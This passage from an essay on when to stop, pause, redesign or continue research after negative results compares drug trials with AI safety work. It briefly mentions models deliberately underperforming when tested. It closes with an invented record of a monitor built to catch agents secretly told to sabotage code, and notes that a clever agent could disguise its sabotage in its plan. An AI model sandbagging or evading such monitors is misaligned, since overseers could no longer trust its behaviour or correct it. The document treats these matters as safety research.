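AI may have made a difference that the trial did not detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. The tasks were much harder than expected, which left the trial with about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

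How reassuring this is depends on whether we measure the effect in percentage points or as a ratio. The data are compatible with an improvement of up to about 7 percentage points, which rules out the 22-point improvement in the plan. But the trial can't rule out an increase from 6.6% to 13%, which would roughly double the number of beginners who succeed. The data therefore support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that AI "did not substantially increase" completion if "substantially" means the effect they planned for, but not if it means a doubling.

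Other results from the trial are weak evidence of a modest effect. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this model after they had seen the main result, so its estimate should be treated with the same caution as a favourable subgroup result in a failed drug trial.

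One of the people who ran the trial drew five lessons from it for METR. The first is that careful trials are too slow to keep up with AI releases. Developers launched four new frontier models during this one, and some participants' AI tools improved partway through, as if a drug company had changed the pill mid-trial. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

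Cost was less of an obstacle. The $1.9 million trial cost at most one-fifteenth as much as the drug trials Prasad and Makary describe. METR suggests running such trials about every six months to check whether people still interpret benchmark results correctly. This would only work for models whose safeguards a company can tighten after release.

Another lesson is that a trial measures the user's skill as well as the model's. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image to it, although doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. People with more practice or better tools might have done better. The trial also tested only beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a team of experts.

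The result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. They were right to do so, because they had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. But as of December 2026, the result is more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the models it describes.

### Statistics and replication

US law gives companies a year to post the results of most drug trials, and regulators expect a power calculation before a large trial begins. No similar rule requires an AI company to register a safety experiment or publish its result. But medicine often falls short of its own standards. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. Since 2017, approvals have most often relied on a single study, and on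 average companies have posted results after the legal deadline.

In February 2026, the FDA made one trial plus supporting evidence its default requirement for approving most drugs. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy. Prasad and Makary, who were senior FDA officials at the time, acknowledged that requiring two successful trials reduces the chance of approving a useless drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They argued that biological evidence can now provide much of that protection.

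Requiring two successful trials makes premature abandonment more likely. If a drug works and each trial has 80% power, the chance that both succeed is only 64%. The rule would reject 36% of such drugs, compared with 20% if one trial were enough. Correcting a false negative requires repeating the trial that failed.

Many readers of AI research can't tell which negative results are inconclusive, because papers often don't report uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is indirect evidence about AI safety today, since the papers date from 2018 to 2024, only about 8% concerned alignment, and the review left out companies' own safety reports. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns that a difference reported without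 such checks isn't necessarily noise.

There are signs of improvement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires a confidence interval or similar measure, and gives full credit only to reports that state the number of runs. The standard's existence doesn't show that companies follow it. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance. Chen and colleagues made their agents write up each method before seeing its score, which prevents an agent from inventing a new rationale afterwards.

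Counting failed benchmarks can still mislead. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three traits explained most of the differences between them: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. If a method fails on four benchmarks, those benchmarks may therefore have measured largely the same trait. Models may also deliberately do worse when they detect a test. Patients also change their behaviour under observation, as they may have in the renal denervation trial, but they seldom try to mislead the investigators.

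AI safety may be more open than medicine about publishing failures. DeepMind's team and Redwood Research both described disappointing results in frank online posts, whereas the main trials of most failed drugs seem to go unpublished. But two posts can't show how many other failures stay private, and nobody has a list of AI safety experiments to check against.

### Who can run the next test

Most of the automated researchers' work used small, openly available models, so outsiders can repeat it. But in one experiment, Chen and colleagues had an agent improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. Researchers elsewhere who doubt this result, or whose own ideas failed on a weaker model, can't get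 access to the early version to run their own tests.

Drug companies also control their own compounds, but a rival can often make a different drug that acts on the same target, as several did with PARP inhibitors. A researcher who needs a particular company's unreleased model has no such alternative. This probably makes researchers more likely to abandon an idea too early if it only works on the strongest models, although nobody has measured the effect.

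Attention may also be concentrated. DeepMind's team had reasonable grounds for giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but researchers elsewhere may have followed without examining the evidence. Krieger found that drug companies reacted most strongly to another company's failure when few others were using the same technology, and network models suggest that a shared bad result does the most damage in that situation. Applying either finding to AI laboratories is plausible but speculative.

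### What each mistake costs

When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that two heart drugs were killing patients, doctors could stop prescribing them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in AI safety may not be correctable in this way. If people wrongly conclude that a very capable model is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the mistake, and the harm could be too great to undo.

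This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before relying on a safety method. Let $L$ be the loss from relying on a method that fails, and $G$ the gain from using one that works. Relying on it makes sense only if the probability $p$ that it works satisfies

$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

If relying on a method would lose nine times as much when it fails as it would gain when it works, we need to be more than 90% confident that it works before relying on it. Someone who is 30% confident should not rely on it, but could still have good reason to spend a week testing it. In medicine, doctors can stop using a drug routinely while research on it continues. AI safety researchers should also separate these two decisions, or the high standard for using a method could end research on it too early.

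If very capable AI arrives soon, pausing a sound method and persisting with a failing one both do more harm. Suppose a team has 18 months in which its work can still matter. Six months on a failing method would use up a third of that time, and pausing a sound method for two years would be the same as abandoning it. Short timelines therefore make it more valuable to run tests that need little time or money and to start early on work that takes a long time. METR argues for starting early on safeguards against biological misuse, because they can take months to develop and a company that waits for a trial to show they are needed may not have them ready.

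## Choosing whether to stop, pause, redesign or continue

After checking a negative result, a researcher or funder has four choices. *Stopping* means ending the work with no plan to return to it. *Pausing* means spending nothing more for now, but keeping the materials and writing down what would justify resuming. *Redesigning* means changing the version or the study and testing again. *Continuing* means collecting more data on the same version.

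| Choice | Evidence that favours it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A strong version failed and the interval excludes any worthwhile benefit, or the study found clear harm | Encainide and flecainide after a heart attack |
| Pause | The idea is still plausible, but nobody can afford a decisive test yet, or other work offers more | Fundamental research on sparse autoencoders at DeepMind |
| Redesign | The study had a specific flaw, preferably a measured one, that the team knows how to fix | Clot removal for stroke |
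| Continue | The version worked as intended, but the study was too small to settle the question | Bisoprolol for heart failure |

A team can stop work on one version of an idea and still pursue the research direction. It can also call a decision to stop a pause because that is less painful. If nobody has written down a condition for resuming the work or a date for checking it, the team has in fact stopped.

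### Whether another test is worth its cost

Another test is worth running only if its result could change what people do. Health economists formally assess this with *value of information* analysis. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as estimating how much a study would improve a later decision, then subtracting what the study costs.

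Suppose an AI safety method has failed its first test, and the team could run a redesigned test for 1 unit of money. The new test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Adopting a sound method is worth 20 units, and adopting an unsound one costs 10. The team will adopt the method if it passes and drop it otherwise. If $p$ is the team's confidence that the method is sound, the test is worth

$$0.8\times20\,p-0.05\times10\,(1-p)-1=16.5p-1.5$$

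| Confidence before the test | Expected gain from adopting a sound method | Expected loss from adopting an unsound one | Cost of the test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.21 × 0.8 × 20 = 3.360 | 0.79 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.395 | 1 | about +2.0 |
| 9.1% | 0.091 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.455 | 0.909 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.455 | 1 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.03 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.480 | 0.97 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.485 | 1 | about −1.0 |

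In the earlier example, one failed test lowered confidence from 30% to about 21% if the tested version might have been inadequate, and to 8% if it was adequate. The redesigned test is clearly worth running at 21% but is just below break-even at 8%. Checking whether the tested version was adequate can therefore be enough to decide whether to run the redesigned test.

At 3% confidence, the test is a waste. With these payoffs, adopting the method makes sense only above 33.3% confidence, and a positive result would raise the team's confidence only to 33.1%, so the team should reject the method whether it passes or fails. Above about 63% confidence, the team would do better to adopt the method without paying for the test.

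One positive result may not be enough when wrongly relying on a safety method would do a lot of damage. It would raise someone's confidence in the method from 21% to only 81%, which is too low if the team needs to be 90% confident. The test might still be worth running as the first of two, since a second, independent success would raise that confidence to nearly 99%.

A test is not worth running if it costs more than a perfect test would be worth. A perfect test would always identify a sound method and never approve an unsound one, so in this example it would be worth $20p$ before subtracting its cost. At 3% confidence that is 0.6, so no test that costs 1 is worth running, however large or careful it is.

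A team can easily get this calculation wrong by using its confidence in the general idea instead of its confidence in the redesigned version. If the team is 21% confident in the idea but has only an even chance of fixing the flaw, the new version has a 10.5% chance of working, and the test is worth 0.2. The team can do better by splitting the work. If it can find out for 0.2 whether the fix succeeded, and spends the other 0.8 only if it did, the plan is worth about 0.9. Krieger makes the same point about drug development, where the option to abandon a project partway through makes it more attractive.

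The team could also spend the money on another project. If that project would return 1 unit more than it costs, the team needs to be at least 15% confident in the redesigned method to prefer it. If the other project would return 2 units more, the threshold rises to 21.2%, slightly above the team's 21% confidence in the method. Pausing then makes more sense than stopping, because the test would again be worth running if the other project ended.

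A funder can face this choice without any negative result. ARIA, a British government research funder, had planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop machine learning for AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first phase funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. ARIA then cancelled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that because AI was improving so quickly, he expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon "by default". The work might have succeeded, but he thought it would add much less than it would have before. ARIA instead put its effort into a broader set of tools for mathematical checking.

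All the numbers in such a calculation are rough guesses, so several values are worth trying for each. If the decision changes between two plausible values of one number, estimating that number more precisely may cost less than running the full test. Fenwick and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis whenever someone publishes new research or a new competitor appears. They also admit that few real decisions use it, partly because people find it complex and hard to interpret. In medicine, the case against running a study should also include what its participants lose if they get the worse treatment.

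### Stopping rules and who applies them

A stopping rule states in advance what result would end the work. X, Google's laboratory for ambitious inventions, set one for Foghorn, a project to make fuel from seawater. The team estimated that fuel could sell for $8 a gallon in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. After allowing $3 for distribution, marketing and profit, the team decided it would stop if it couldn't make the equivalent of a gallon of petrol for $5 within five years.

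After two years, the cost looked closer to $15, and petrol had dropped to about $3, according to Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change*. Kathy Cooper, who led the project, ended it and was then promoted, which probably made stopping seem less dangerous to other project leaders.

X would set the rule at the start because people think more clearly before they have put money and emotion into a project. That is sensible, but writing your own rule may not help much. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments in which senior executives tended to stay committed to failing products. Neither choosing their own stopping rule at launch nor having better information did much to change this. Bringing in a new person to make the decision worked best, and committing to a rule that was already fixed worked slightly less well, but nothing removed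 the bias completely.

Evidence from real companies supports this. In *Escalation of commitment in NPD and cost saving IT projects*, van der Pas and van der Pas (2019) studied 820 projects that needed approval at successive stages. Projects were more likely to pass a stage if the same manager had also approved the previous one. Managers may have been defending their earlier decisions, although a manager who knows a project well may sometimes have good reasons to approve it again. Dalrymple's account of the ARIA decision also shows how a second person can help. He already thought he would probably choose none of the applicants, but hadn't considered cancelling the selection until a colleague suggested it.

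The size of the bias is uncertain. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for a classic 1976 study's finding that personal responsibility makes people persist.

Past mistakes can also affect the next decision. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (2026), asked 126 managers to imagine reviewing a car airbag sensor that was going to miss its profit, sales and market share targets. Some had first read that they had rejected a brake sensor and then watched a competitor succeed with a similar one. The others had read that they had launched the brake sensor and it failed. The first group was more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale.

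The effect was fairly small, and without a neutral group we can't tell which of the two stories changed people's minds. But the result is a useful warning to anyone who has just read about olaparib or stomach ulcers that regret over one abandoned idea is not evidence for another.

These experiments measured only whether people persisted with failing projects, so they can't show whether stopping rules also kill good ones. A rule that made managers cancel everything would have looked perfect. A team that worries about abandoning work too early therefore needs a rule that specifies both what result would end the work and how good the evidence must be before that result counts. For example, a team might agree to stop only if the version tested worked as intended and the confidence interval excludes the smallest worthwhile benefit.

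Staged funding builds stopping points into a project. In *Know when to fold ’em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy research and lets its staff cancel, shrink or extend projects that are under way. Staff often made such changes, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Goldstein and Kearney think this flexibility can make public funding more productive when the funder also takes big risks at the start. However, nobody knows how the cancelled projects would have turned out.

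Stages can also give false reassurance. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, found that projects at the phone maker Sony Ericsson could gather momentum through a process meant to limit early commitment. One reason was that uncertainty in the early stages made it hard to show that a business case was wrong.

### Agreeing on a fair test in advance

Before the results arrive, supporters and critics of an idea should agree on which version to test, the baseline, the endpoint, and how to check that the version worked as intended. Each should also write down what they expect and how much a failure would change their mind. After the results of DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders were out, Marks and Nanda argued about what the test had measured. If they had written down their predictions beforehand, they might have found the disagreement in time to choose a better task.

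In a *registered report*, researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers can point out flaws while there is still time to fix them. The journal then promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

There is good evidence that registered reports bring more negative results into print. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported each paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but 96% seems too high to reflect how often psychologists' hypotheses are correct.

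Simply posting a plan online (*preregistration*) seems to do much less. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* (Pick, Takola and colleagues) reports that many of these plans are vague and that researchers often depart from them without saying so. In one study it reviews, preregistration prevented people from fishing for significant results only when it included a detailed analysis plan, and especially a power calculation.

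None of these studies measured whether researchers then made better decisions about stopping or continuing. Even the evidence on research quality is mostly observational. The Center for Open Science's *Initial Evidence That Registered Reports Are Associated with Greater Research Rigor* quotes a lead researcher's warning that nobody had assigned studies to the format at random. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the work in psychology, also found limited evidence. The main reason to use Registered Reports after a negative result is that they make it harder to change the criteria for judging a study after seeing its results.

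### A small reserve for people who disagree

If researchers all follow the same calculation, they may all drop an idea at once. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, suggest that funders could give most of their money to the most promising ideas and regularly set aside smaller amounts for others. This is modelled on a good strategy for choosing between slot machines, which is to usually play the one that seems best but occasionally try the rest. In fields where changing direction means buying new equipment, they suggest protecting a few laboratories with long grants instead.

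Researchers who are always assigned the unpromising ideas will probably earn less credit, so funders may need to compensate them. Experts often disagree about which ideas are promising, but assigning ideas by lottery would avoid having to settle that. Assigning ideas is also harder in medicine, because a doctor can't ethically enrol patients in a trial of a treatment that the doctor thinks is worse.

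The proposal rests on models and argument, and nobody knows how large the reserve should be. It would make sense to give each group a time limit and ask for a different test from the one that failed, because the reserve could otherwise support failed ideas indefinitely.

### Closing a project so that someone can reopen it

Most of the value of a paused project can disappear when the people who understood it leave. X documented its project Makani, which spent 13 years building kites that generate electricity and closed in 2020. *The Makani Collection* includes a three-part technical report, the source code, a simulation tool, flight data and a promise not to enforce the project's patents. A few days after its release, Kitekraft, a German company working on a similar design, called it a "treasure chest" in *Taking over the Baton from Makani* (2020). This shows that another company wanted the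 material, but not that the material led to a better kite.

An AI safety team should keep its code, prompts, training data and random seeds, along with the exact version of each model. If a company may withdraw the model, the team should also save the model's answers, because they may be impossible to reproduce later.

The published result should include the smallest worthwhile benefit, the confidence interval and any evidence about whether the version worked as intended. Favero, Belardinelli and colleagues (2025) say in *Making Null Results Credible* that the ideal null result is precise. Many negative results are imprecise, but they are still worth publishing if the researchers call them inconclusive. Listing what the study did not test also helps keep readers from treating a failure on one small model as a failure of the whole idea.

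A *reopening condition* is a stated finding or technical change that would justify resuming the work. X's Foghorn project had a fairly good one. North American Clean Energy's *News from Alphabet re Makani Airborne Wind* reports that the project could not move forward until someone found a cheap way to make large amounts of carbon-neutral hydrogen. This condition identifies the obstacle, and people outside X can tell whether anyone has removed it. A target price would have made it better, since people can disagree about what counts as cheap.

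A good condition for reopening an AI research direction specifies a test, a score and a person who will check whether the score has been reached. "When better models are available" is a poor condition because it is nearly always true.

### A model record

The following record is for an invented method. An AI agent writes a plan before it edits code, and a second model, the *comparer*, raises an alarm if the agent's actions don't match its plan. To test the method, researchers secretly instruct some agents to sabotage the code. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier calculation.

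| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Research direction | Catching sabotage by comparing an agent's plan with its actions |
| Version tested | A monitor that uses a small model as the comparer |
| Baseline | A monitor that reads only the agent's actions |
| Endpoint | Share of sabotaged runs caught, with false alarms on 1% of honest runs |
| Smallest worthwhile benefit | 10 percentage points more than the baseline |
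| Prediction before the test | 30% chance that the idea is sound; 50% chance that this version is inadequate |
| Check on the version, agreed beforehand | The comparer must spot 80% of cases in which researchers have paired a plan with the wrong actions |
| Result | The monitor caught 52% and the baseline 50%, with 200 sabotaged runs each; difference 2 points, interval from −8 to +12 |
| Result of the check | The comparer spotted only 45% |
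| Interpretation | Inconclusive, and the version was inadequate; confidence in the idea stays at about 30% |
| Decision | Redesign: use a larger comparer, repeat the check, and run the full test only if it passes |
| Value of the next test | 70% chance that the larger comparer passes, so a 21% chance that the new version works; worth about +2.0 even without the saving from checking first |
| Stopping rule | Stop if the comparer passes and the interval excludes a 10-point benefit; pause if the comparer fails again |
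| Reopening condition if paused | An affordable model spots 80% of the mismatches; one named colleague tests new models every six months |
| Disagreement | One colleague would stop now, because a clever agent could write a plan that disguises its sabotage; she has two weeks to build one |
| Who makes the next decision | A researcher from another team |
| Kept and published | Code, prompts, model versions, all the runs, and a report that includes the failed check |
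| Use in the meantime | Nobody relies on the monitor as a safeguard |

The team's confidence in the idea stays at about 30% because a comparer this poor would probably have failed whether or not the idea was sound. Without the check, the team would have had to guess how much of the failure was due to the version it tested.

The next test will use 400 sabotaged runs for each monitor, which gives it about 80% power to detect a 10-point benefit. If the new monitor is no better than the baseline, the result has about an 80% chance of triggering the stopping rule. If the new monitor is 10 points better, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 2.5%.
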